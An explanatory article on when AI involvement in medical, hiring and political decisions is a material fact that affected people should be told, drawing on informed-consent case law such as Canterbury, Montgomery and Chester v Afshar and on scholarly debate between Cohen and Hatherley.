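# What counts as material disclosure of AI involvement to affected people

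## What does it mean to disclose AI involvement?

Disclosing AI involvement means telling people that an artificial intelligence system had a part in a message, recommendation or decision that concerns them. Hospitals use AI to identify patients who may be getting worse, employers use it to sort job applications, and political campaigns use it to argue with voters. The people affected often do not know. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 46% of US adults were unsure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care.

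The debate over disclosure is mostly about which facts to include, since hardly anyone proposes disclosing everything. Hospitals and personnel offices use many programs, and a list of every one that handled a person's file would make it hard to find the few facts that person could use. Much of the debate borrows the term "material" from medical law. A fact is material if a reasonable person in the affected person's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding what to do.

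### Affected people and ways of telling them

A person is affected if an AI system's output bears on their care, opportunities, beliefs or legal position, whether or not they use the system. Rules and product designs tend to protect the user, but the affected person is often someone else. Even an assistant built for a single owner involves other people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) collects proposals for protecting bystanders whom an owner's microphone, camera or wearable device happens to pick up, including visible signs of recording and a way to opt out. A patient whose doctor consults a model is in a similar position, but the stakes are higher.

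AI involvement is any part an AI system plays in producing a message, recommendation or decision, from background tool to sole decision-maker. This deliberately broad definition covers simple statistical models as well as chatbots, and it leaves open whether a given part is worth disclosing.

Notice means telling a person that AI is involved, without asking permission. It can be a poster in a waiting room, a line under an email, or a sentence from a nurse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI systems that make diagnostic or triage determinations in sub-Saharan Africa, says patients must be told even if they already suspect that AI is being used, because one patient's correct guess doesn't ensure that the next patient will know. It prefers simple forms of notice: a spoken statement from a health worker, a visual sign on a phone, or a standard sentence in the local language.

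An explanation goes further than a notice, which can be the same for everyone. It describes what the system contributed to a particular result, such as one applicant's score or the reading of one patient's scan, and how far people can rely on that description. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to the output of explanation algorithms, which are programs that try to show why a model gave its answer. The card would state what the explanation can show and what its limits are. It would be mainly for the organisations that deploy a system, but they could also use it when explaining an individual outcome to the person affected, which is a separate duty under the European Union's AI Act.

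Consent is a person's informed and voluntary permission, which they could have withheld. If they cannot withhold it, they have only been given notice, even if they sign a form. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* calls its principle "agent-aware informed consent", but would have patients told that a computer analysed their data, that it works from learned patterns, and that they may ask for a human to review the output. This gives patients notice and a right to human review, but does not ask for their permission.

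Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, separate these acts by how much information the patient gets and what the patient has to do. Their "disclosure" is notice in the sense above, such as a statement on the hospital's website, and the patient doesn't have to do anything. Assent requires a spoken or written notification and the patient's agreement, as before a physical examination or the insertion of a drip. Informed consent requires a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives, as before surgery. They place AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes, under assent. A patient who refuses the scribe takes on no extra risk, because the doctor writes the notes instead.

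The scheme grew out of interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US network. In the accompanying questionnaire, participants agreed firmly that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were White and most had degrees, so the results are a poor guide to how common this combination of views is. They do suggest that the distinction between being told about AI and being able to opt out of its use makes sense to people outside ethics departments.

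### Degrees of involvement

The statement "we use AI" conveys very little because the amount an AI system does varies so widely. Most cases fall into one of five degrees of involvement.

A background tool sorts, checks or flags material as part of the staff's routine work, and only they see its output. A draft is AI-written text that a person may edit before sending it as their own. A recommendation is a finding, option or ranking that a person can accept or reject. A decision takes effect without a person checking it first. In a direct conversation, the affected person exchanges messages with the AI system.

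Decisions in this strict sense are still uncommon in medicine. *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* cites IDx-DR as an exception. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised, and it looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her co-authors limited their guidance to tools with human oversight because autonomous ones were so rare. They also note that doctors do not usually discuss older decision-support tools, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, with patients, although these tools affect treatment.

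As AI's role moves from background tool to decision-maker, less human judgement is applied before its output takes effect. Direct conversation does not fit neatly on this scale. A chatbot may only give out opening hours, but it generates its answers on the spot and no colleague reads them before the user does. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) puts a chatbot on a higher level than a leaflet with the same content.

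Koliou and colleagues' own scale, made for surgery, runs from backstage editing through fixed patient information, interactive education and individual prediction to influence on the choice of treatment. For example, an app for a patient facing bowel surgery might start by showing an approved leaflet in plain language. The hospital could then add a chatbot that answers questions from the leaflet, then an estimate of the patient's own risk of complications, then a ranking of the treatment options. Each addition moves the app up a level, though the patient may notice little more than a new button. Koliou and colleagues classify a tool by the most influential thing it does, and a clinician's review does not lower its level. The scale rests on their own consensus, and nobody has yet tested whether two people using it would put the same system on the same level. Still, the underlying idea is hard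 to dispute. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) remark in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that a spelling aid nobody notices and a risk estimate that changes the treatment do not call for the same conversation.

### Three things people call "consent to AI"

If a hospital form has a box reading "I consent to the use of AI in my care", a patient who ticks it could be agreeing to any of three things that Koliou and colleagues distinguish.

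Disclosing AI involvement means telling people that AI played a part in a decision or service that affects them, as when a surgeon mentions that a model estimated the risks of an operation. This gives the patient information and need not involve asking for agreement. It is separate from consent to the treatment or transaction itself, such as an operation, a loan or a job application, and from permission to use personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital needs a lawful basis for processing personal data and must meet a further condition for health data, but the patient's consent is only one way to satisfy these requirements. A patient can therefore validly agree to an operation without being told about the model, and the hospital can lawfully process their records without their consent.

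*Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* describes two functions of consent. One is to permit acts that would otherwise violate a patient's body and freedom, such as surgery or giving drugs. Asking patients how they feel violates neither, so it needs no consent. Using a model to read a patient's file looks more like asking a question than performing surgery, so this function does not easily explain why patients should be told about the software. The paper's case for telling them rests partly on the other function of consent, which is to let doctor and patient decide together, and partly on patients' control over their health data.

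Patients also object to AI for different reasons. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that respect for autonomy does not give patients an unrestricted right to choose which tools clinicians use to help them think, and asks instead which interest a refusal protects. One patient may dislike having their records sent to an outside company. Another may doubt that anyone checks the output, have experienced discrimination from institutions, or wonder whether anyone tested the model on people like them. The first worry concerns data permission, and a new lawful basis or a better contract might settle it. The worry about testing concerns AI's part in the care, so a data agreement would not resolve it. The hospital cannot tell from a single tick-box which worry it has addressed.

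### Five cases

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, provides hospitals with a model that monitors patients for it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the software gives each emergency and admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and that high scores trigger alerts to staff. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the current version. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients, depending on the health system, had sepsis.

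Everyone on the wards is affected, including the patient who gets a needless blood test and the one with sepsis whose score stayed low. For most of them the model stays in the background, but when it triggers an alert, it comes closer to making a recommendation. The patient sees a nurse with a needle. A patient who knew about the alert could ask what prompted the test, mention something missing from the record, or decline an antibiotic. Patients could opt out of the scoring altogether only if the hospital had built a way to do so. The case also shows how separate permission to use data can be from telling patients about the model or letting them opt out. Ethics boards waived informed consent for the study's use of 227,091 hospital encounters because they judged the risk minimal.

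In the British breast screening programme, two trained readers look at every mammogram. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI could replace one reader, support the readers, or sort the scans so that people read fewer of the low-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it, the software in MASAI sent scans of low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results, and scans with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had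 passed them.

"AI and a radiologist read your scan" would be true in both trials, though the software reduced the number of human readers in one and added a reader in the other. The woman who had the scan usually sees only the result, not how it was reached. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* notes that patients in that neighbouring field rarely learn when AI contributed materially to a finding. Patients who did learn could ask better questions, seek a second opinion or report an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. One focus group participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know specifically whether the AI had made the finding.

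Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a patient portal, a secure website. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published from 2023 to 2025, of language models that draft the doctors' replies. In live pilots, the drafts mostly appeared in the doctor's inbox in Epic's software. Doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

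When a patient receives an AI-drafted message under their doctor's name, the text gives them little reason to wonder who wrote it. In a survey of 1,455 people by Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025), more than three-quarters were satisfied with the reply whether a human or an AI had written it. A patient who knew AI was involved could ask whether the doctor had read the message through, point out something it missed, or call.

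An employer receives several hundred applications for one post. Software scores and ranks them, and a recruiter reads from the top until there are enough people to interview. The affected people are the applicants, none of whom uses the system. They see a web form, then get an invitation, a rejection or no reply. The ranking is formally a recommendation, but it is in effect a decision for the applicant in place 240, whose file the recruiter never opens. Stein and colleagues use the term "nominal autonomy" for a similar problem in medicine, where people defer so readily to a system that their oversight exists in name only. An applicant who knew of the ranking could correct a wrong date, ask for a person to read the file, request an adjustment for a disability, or complain. They could also withdraw, but would then lose their chance at the job.

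A campaign group sets up a chatbot to persuade voters to back a policy, such as a new tax to pay for public transport, and invites them to discuss it online. The voter is both the user and the affected person, and the system bears on their beliefs. They see every word of the conversation and may see a label saying that they are talking to an AI, but the label leaves out who set up the chatbot and what it has been instructed to achieve. Someone who knew those things could close the window, discount the arguments, look up the other side's case or ask the chatbot to make it. The voter loses almost nothing by refusing, unlike the patient on the ward.

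The same questions apply to each of these people. Which facts about the AI's role would matter to them? If someone tells them those facts, do they understand them, and do they act differently? If harm follows, does their knowledge or consent reduce the responsibility of the people who built, bought or used the system?

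## When is a fact material in medical law?

Courts developed tests for what doctors must tell patients because injured patients kept suing over risks that nobody had mentioned to them. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what competent doctors customarily disclose. Under the reasonable-patient standard, they must disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant. Courts moved towards the patient's view in *Canterbury v. Spence* (US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 1972), *Rogers v. Whitaker* (High Court of Australia, 1992) and *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015).

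### The professional standard

In England the professional standard goes back to Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper, even if other doctors did things differently. In Sidaway (1985) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered whether this rule covered warnings as well as treatment. The patient had become severely disabled after spinal surgery that carried a 1% to 2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots. Most of the judges kept the professional standard in some form, though the UK Supreme Court later interpreted only Lord Diplock as accepting it without qualification.

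Lord Diplock regarded a warning as part of the treatment. He thought choosing which risks to mention, and how, took the same kind of skill as the rest of a doctor's work, so medical experts should judge it in the same way. He also thought that volunteering a risk could only deter patients from an operation their doctor believed they needed.

This argument works only if health is all the patient cares about. Lord Scarman, who rejected the professional standard in the same case, pointed out that patients have aims and circumstances their doctors may know nothing about. Some patients will accept a shorter life for a better one, or put up with pain to avoid a scar, and medical training does not equip a doctor to judge whether they are right.

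The D.C. Circuit had already objected that the custom may not exist. If most doctors say nothing about a risk, a court may mistake their silence for a deliberate policy, and a doctor who testifies to "the custom" may only be reporting what he would do himself. The UK Supreme Court added that doctors often disagree about warnings because they differ over how much respect they owe their patients, not over medicine, and that courts approve these differences when they defer to each doctor's view.

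### Three warnings that patients never got

In February 1959, the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades, for a suspected ruptured disc. By the family's account, Spence never mentioned paralysis, and when Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed while unattended. Within hours he could not move his legs, and nine years later he still needed crutches.

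Canterbury's surgeon, Spence, put the risk of paralysis at about 1% and thought that mentioning it was bad practice because patients might refuse surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled against Canterbury without letting the jury decide, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling and ordered a new trial. It held that a risk is material when a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's situation, would probably weigh it in deciding whether to have the treatment. The second jury found against Canterbury, according to AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from an association of operating-room nurses, but the court's test survived.

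Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. In 1984 an eye surgeon, Christopher Rogers, advised an operation that he said would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. The operation restored no sight, and she then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and lost the sight in that eye too. The condition follows about one in 14,000 such operations, and is slightly more common after an old injury like hers. Rogers testified that it had not occurred to him to mention the risk. Some reputable doctors testified that they would not have warned her either, which would normally have protected him under the professional standard. The High Court of Australia refused to apply that standard to advice and upheld her award of about A$808,000.

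Nadine Montgomery, a short woman with insulin-dependent diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Babies of diabetic mothers tend to have more of their weight around the shoulders, and the risk that the shoulders would be too wide for the pelvis, known as shoulder dystocia, was 9% to 10%. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan thought a grave injury to the baby very unlikely and believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. The baby's shoulders got stuck. During the 12 minutes it took to deliver him, pressure on the umbilical cord cut off his oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy as a result.

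The Scottish courts found for the health board because a responsible body of doctors would not have warned her. The UK Supreme Court reversed them and replaced the professional standard for disclosing risks with the test the Australian judges had stated in Whitaker's case. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

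Spence and McLellan kept quiet for much the same reason. They expected the information to change what patients chose. This reason did little for their defence, because giving it was close to admitting that the information was material.

### Why the size of the risk does not settle it

In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit collected earlier American rulings on undisclosed risks. Ordering these rulings and the three main cases by the probability of the risk does not reveal a threshold for materiality.

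| Undisclosed risk | Probability | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's shoulders stick in labour | 9–10% | UK Supreme Court | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Earlier US court | Disclosure required |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Earlier US court | Doctor not liable |
| Paralysis after spinal surgery | About 1% | D.C. Circuit | For the jury to decide |
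| Loss of hearing | 1% | Earlier US court | Disclosure required |
| Perforated oesophagus | 1 in 500 to 1 in 250 | Earlier US court | Doctor not liable |
| Blindness in the only good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | High Court of Australia | Doctor liable |
| Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Earlier US court | Doctor not liable |

Rogers had to mention a risk roughly 200 times smaller than the one in the case about the lost eye. Some of the difference comes from the tests the courts used, since Kansas, where that case arose, then measured disclosure by professional practice. But much of it comes from Whitaker's situation. She had one working eye and could do without the operation. Losing the sight of that eye would harm her far more than it would harm someone with two working eyes.

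The UK Supreme Court said that judges cannot reduce materiality to percentages. They should also consider the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, how much the benefits of the treatment matter to her, and the alternatives and their risks. Montgomery's alternative was a caesarean section, which carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. When the alternative is that safe, even a modest risk in vaginal delivery is worth knowing about.

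The percentage also depends on which event is counted. The Scottish judges had considered the risk of serious injury to the baby, which was about 0.2% for nerve damage to the arm and less than 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death. The UK Supreme Court considered the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, which was at least 45 times higher. It treated this as a harm in itself, because freeing the baby can mean cutting through the mother's pelvic joint or pushing the baby back into the womb for an emergency caesarean. Neither court disputed the figures, and the result depended largely on whether the mother's ordeal counted as a harm.

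### The reasonable person and the actual patient

The first limb of the test in *Montgomery* concerns a reasonable person "in the patient's position", meaning one with the patient's medical history and circumstances. The reasonable person in Whitaker's position therefore has one good eye, and the one in Montgomery's has diabetes and a small pelvis. Judges or juries decide what such a person would want to know. They need doctors to tell them how likely a complication is and how bad it would be, but not whether a patient would care about it.

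The second limb is about what the doctor knows, or should know, about this patient. Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications, and the day before surgery she asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it. She never asked whether operating on the right eye could harm the left, and some doctors testified that only that exact question would have required Rogers to mention sympathetic ophthalmia. The High Court of Australia found this curious. The trial judge had decided that Rogers owed her the warning because of her evident concern. The High Court suggested that he might have owed it to a reasonable person with one good eye even if she had expressed no concern, but Whitaker had not challenged the judge on that point.

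The Scottish judges likewise expected Montgomery to ask the right question. She had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but they held that a general worry did not require McLellan to give her the facts. The UK Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, since the patients who know least cannot ask the right question. The D.C. Circuit had taken the same view in 1972, adding that patients may be too overawed, frightened or ashamed to ask.

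A more generous rule would require doctors to disclose whatever the particular patient would have considered important. The D.C. Circuit agreed that this would be best for patients but rejected it because doctors would have to guess at unvoiced concerns. The second limb partly adopts this rule by counting a patient's unusual priorities once the doctor knows of them or should have noticed them. If a patient gives no sign of such a priority, the doctor need only disclose what a reasonable person in her position would want to know.

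### When a doctor need not tell

In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient without consent if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. The D.C. Circuit said that the harm from waiting must be imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause, and that the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

Doctors also need not disclose risks that the patient already knows about, that people generally know about, such as infection after surgery, or that the doctor could not reasonably have known about. A patient may tell the doctor she would rather not discuss risks, which the UK Supreme Court compared to ignoring the leaflet in a box of medicine.

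Therapeutic privilege, the exception most open to abuse, lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. It covers, for instance, a patient so distressed by the news that she could no longer decide rationally, but not one who would calmly refuse treatment. All three courts limited it, and the D.C. Circuit warned that it could otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself". McLellan could not rely on it because her policy was to withhold the risk from diabetic women in general so that they would not choose a caesarean.

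Doctors need to select the facts that matter to a patient, not simply disclose everything. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform patients by bombarding them with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature. How much patients take in has to be established by research rather than by judges.

### What the doctor still decides

Doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend, but *Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave that decision to doctors.

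Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains. His cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen with him, because he had no pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, and his family argued that she should at least have told him about them. The court applied the professional standard and held that she had no duty to mention the drugs, because she did not consider them a reasonable option and a responsible body of doctors agreed with her.

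The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which a doctor, supported by a responsible body of opinion, considers only four reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, with their risks and benefits, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable. She need not mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would offer them. But she cannot mention only the treatment she prefers.

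Counsel for the family objected that this undermined the patient's right to choose, because a patient cannot choose an option that the doctor has already removed. The UK Supreme Court replied that doctors would otherwise have to describe treatments they thought clinically unsuitable, and that patients would be overwhelmed with options. This is consistent with Montgomery's case, because no responsible body of doctors had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable option for her. The objection still has some force, because two competent doctors may describe different options to patients with the same illness, and neither patient will know what the other was told.

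Professional practice also matters in the United States. Even the D.C. Circuit accepted that a doctor who breaks a professional custom of disclosing a risk may be liable, though it held that the duty to disclose can go beyond custom. Its ruling did not bind the states, many of which still use the professional standard. A doctor's silence about the same risk can therefore be negligent in one state and acceptable in another.

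### Would the warning have changed anything?

To win her case, a patient who proves that her doctor withheld a material risk must also prove that the risk occurred and injured her, and that the failure to warn caused the injury. To show causation, she must ordinarily prove that she would have decided differently with a proper warning.

A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the patient's decision. The D.C. Circuit refused to limit disclosure to risks that would make the patient refuse, partly because two risks together may change a decision that neither would change alone. A doctor can therefore wrongly withhold a material fact and owe no damages because the patient would have gone ahead anyway. In Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2018), a woman who had insisted on a hysterectomy suffered permanent nerve pain. She lost her claim partly because the court found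 that she would have had the operation even with a warning. The court also found that gynaecologists at the time did not understand the risk well enough to have a duty to mention it.

Courts differ on whether to ask what a prudent person would have decided if told of the risk, or what the actual patient would have decided. The D.C. Circuit chose a prudent person in the patient's position. It reasoned that an injured patient's own answer is a guess, influenced by the injury. Under this rule, a patient with unusual but sincere reasons for refusing may lose. In Montgomery's case, the judges asked what she herself would have done. The trial judge did not believe her when she said she would have chosen a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court did, largely because McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for one.

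The House of Lords loosened the causation requirement in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). Carole Chester asked the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar about the risks of spinal surgery for her long-standing back pain. By her account, which the trial judge accepted, he replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. The operation carried a 1% to 2% risk of serious nerve damage. She had it three days later, and although Afshar performed it competently, it left her partially paralysed. The judge found that, if warned, she would have postponed the operation and sought other opinions, but she never claimed that she would have refused it permanently.

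On one view, Afshar's silence made a difference, because Chester would have had a 98% to 99% chance of escaping the injury if she had had the operation on a later date. But the later operation would have carried the same risk, so his silence had not increased the danger she faced. Lord Hoffmann compared her argument to that of a gambler who says he would have come back and played the following week if he had been told the odds at roulette.

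Chester won by three votes to two. Lord Hope, in the majority, conceded that she could not win under the ordinary rules of causation. He decided for her on policy grounds, because those rules would give a remedy to patients who were sure they would have refused treatment but not to those who would have found the decision hard, and who perhaps needed the warning most. Lord Steyn called the result a "narrow and modest departure" from the usual principles. The dissenters thought it wrong to award potentially very large damages for a breach that had not made the patient physically worse off. Khoury (2005), in *Chester v. Afshar*, observes that the court had not previously gone so far and did so to help a claimant it thought deserving. The UK Supreme Court did not need to revisit the point, since Montgomery won on the ordinary causation test.

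### Facts about the doctor

All these cases concern a treatment's possible effects or the alternatives to it. A doctor's use of AI is usually neither, so two cases about the doctor are closer precedents.

In Johnson v. Kokemoor (1996), a Wisconsin patient needed surgery on an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain. She asked the surgeon how often he had done the operation, and by her account he answered "dozens" of times. He had operated on an aneurysm in that position twice, and never on one as large as hers. He also put the risk of death or serious harm at about 2%, while her experts testified that it was many times higher for a surgeon with so little experience. The operation left her severely paralysed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about his inexperience, about how much the risk varied between surgeons, and about his failure to refer her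 to a more experienced one. In this case, the surgeon's inexperience also affected the patient's risk. In Duttry v. Patterson (2001), Pennsylvania's highest court held instead that a surgeon's personal experience falls outside informed consent even if the patient asks about it.

Moore v. Regents of the University of California (1990) concerned a doctor's motives. John Moore had his spleen removed as treatment for leukaemia. According to his complaint, his doctor already planned to use the tissue for research with commercial potential, and later patented a line of cells grown from it. The California Supreme Court allowed Moore's nondisclosure claim to proceed, though it rejected his claim to own the cells. It held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests unrelated to the patient's health that may affect their judgement. Without that disclosure, Moore had no reason to question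 whose interests the advice served, and he did not have to show that the operation was unnecessary or riskier than he had been told.

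## Is a clinician's use of AI a material fact?

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a patient has given informed consent if his doctor doesn't tell him that she relied on AI. In Cohen's example, a man with prostate cancer can either have his prostate removed or have doctors monitor the tumour. His doctor recommends the operation and takes time to explain its benefits and its risks, which include impotence and incontinence. She doesn't mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his record. The man knows the risks and the alternative, which the courts in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* thought a patient should know, but he doesn't know how his doctor reached her recommendation.

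In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2024) rejects what he calls the "disclosure thesis", the claim that clinicians are morally obliged to disclose their use of medical AI to patients. He considers only decision-support tools, which inform a human who makes the final decision, and only those that stop learning before they reach the clinic. He asks whether a clinician who doesn't tell patients does something wrong, and leaves aside whether telling them would be wise or kind.

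Defenders of the thesis appeal to risk, patients' rights, autonomy and materiality. The materiality argument has the most serious consequence, because if it is right, the man with prostate cancer has not given informed consent to his operation.

### The materiality argument and its test

The argument runs as follows:

1. Clinicians must tell patients the facts that are material to their decisions.
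2. A fact is material if telling patients about it would lead a substantial number of them to decide differently about their treatment.
3. Telling patients that AI contributed to a recommendation would lead a substantial number of them to decide differently.
4. Therefore clinicians must tell patients when AI contributed to a recommendation.

Findley, Woods and colleagues put forward this version in *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2020). By Hatherley's account, they expect patients to change their decisions partly because hype and scare stories have given many people strong feelings about AI. They also appeal to algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs better.

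Courts leave materiality to judges and juries, but if it depends on how many people would change their minds, researchers can measure it. Spece, Yokum and colleagues (2014), including Christopher Robertson, the law professor who later wrote the AI article with Findley, proposed an experiment to do this in *An empirical method for materiality*. Like the D.C. Circuit, they distrusted an injured patient's own account of what she would have decided, and they wanted to replace some of the guessing. In the experiment, researchers describe the same medical choice to two randomly assigned groups and mention the disputed fact to only one. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so the difference between their consent rates estimates the effect of disclosure.

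Spece and colleagues asked 691 people to imagine that a cardiologist had recommended a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Half the versions described a patient at high risk without the stent, and half a patient at low risk. The cardiologist part-owned the hospital where he would do the procedure. He either said nothing about this, disclosed it, or disclosed it and added that researchers had linked such arrangements to biased prescribing. Participants were significantly less likely to accept the stent when he disclosed his stake, with or without the added warning. Spece and colleagues concluded that the stake was material and that doctors arguably already had a legal duty to disclose it.

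Disclosure seems to have made the mock patients generally warier of the recommendation without helping them work out whether it was a good one. They were more willing to have the stent when they needed it more, but the researchers did not find that disclosure strengthened this link. This matters for AI because a patient told only that "AI was involved" has even less to go on than one told that the doctor owns the hospital.

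The test has other limits as a measure of materiality. Someone has to decide how many changed decisions count as "substantial", which no experiment can settle. The comparison also captures only the net change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 men with prostate cancer, 100 refuse surgery because a computer suggested it, while another 100 who would have refused accept because they trust computers more than doctors. The consent rate stays the same, although 200 men changed their decisions. And under the legal test, a fact can be material if a patient would give it weight, even if it wouldn't change her mind. A large difference in consent rates is therefore good evidence that people give a fact weight, but finding no difference is poor evidence that they don't.

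### Cohen's reading of American law

Cohen concludes that American courts would generally not hold a doctor liable for failing to mention AI. Under the professional standard, a court would look for a custom among doctors, but a new technology has none, so the court would have to look for something comparable. Cohen suggests other influences on a doctor's judgement, such as vague memories of a medical school lecture, what colleagues did during training, recent journal articles and the last 30 patients the doctor saw. The law doesn't require doctors to list these, and most patients would find it odd if they did. If AI advice is another such input, Cohen thinks it implausible that a court would find it material even under the reasonable-patient standard.

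Cohen then compares using AI to choosing a drug by consulting a horoscope or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know if a doctor did that. Some AI systems might seem similar, because not even their developers can explain a particular result. Cohen replies that the main problem with the toy is that nobody has any reason to believe it works, rather than its opacity. Doctors have prescribed aspirin without being able to explain how it works, but they have good reason to believe that it does. That reason can be second-hand, since most doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator's approval.

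The comparison with textbooks and aspirin fails when a doctor lacks good grounds for trusting an AI system, and her reliance on it then looks material. Cohen wonders whether consent law is the right tool here, because a legislature could require evidence of reliability directly. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes the related ethical argument that disclosing a tool to patients does not lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet. A doctor with no good reason to trust a system should usually not rely on it, even if she tells her patients.

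Cohen also considers cases about who treated the patient and why. In Perna v. Pirozzi (1983), a New Jersey patient asked for a particular urologist, but two of that urologist's partners operated while he was off duty. The state's highest court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In Hurley v. Kirk (2017), Oklahoma's highest court required a surgeon to get the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. One could argue that a doctor who passes on a computer's recommendation has likewise brought in a substitute. Cohen considers this the best argument for a duty to disclose, and strongest when the doctor adopts the recommendations automatically. But both cases concerned surgery, where patients have more reason to expect a particular person to treat them, and some states limit informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures.

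He finds other precedents less persuasive. Moore's doctor concealed a research interest that could have worked against his patient, whereas hospitals ideally adopt AI to improve care. The comparison would be closer if a hospital bought a system mainly to save money and some patients got worse care as a result. Johnson v. Kokemoor, about the inexperienced surgeon, might apply to a doctor who could not do the job without AI, but most American courts have refused to make doctors disclose their inexperience.

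Cohen therefore sees a plausible claim mainly where the system is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision, serves some goal other than the patient's health, or contributes to surgery. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks might also be liable, although Cohen notes that few patients will know to ask. He is not sure that courts would accept even these claims.

Five years later, courts had given little indication of whether he was right. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, still found little case law and no general duty to disclose, except when a patient asks or AI is material to the treatment decision. English judges have not yet decided whether doctors must disclose the risk that machine-learning advice is wrong for a particular patient, according to *Ten years on*, a 2026 article on the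 law since *Montgomery*. The article's example is Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with data from a single New York cancer hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed bias in the drugs it recommended for their patients.

### Hatherley's four objections

Hatherley turns Cohen's comparison with lectures and journals into a moral argument. He asks why clinicians should disclose AI if they needn't disclose everything that influences their judgement. One answer is that a lecture contains nothing about the man with prostate cancer, while the AI system processed his record and its output favoured surgery for him. Di Palma and colleagues make the same distinction, counting AI's influence as material when clinicians use its output as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent care is.

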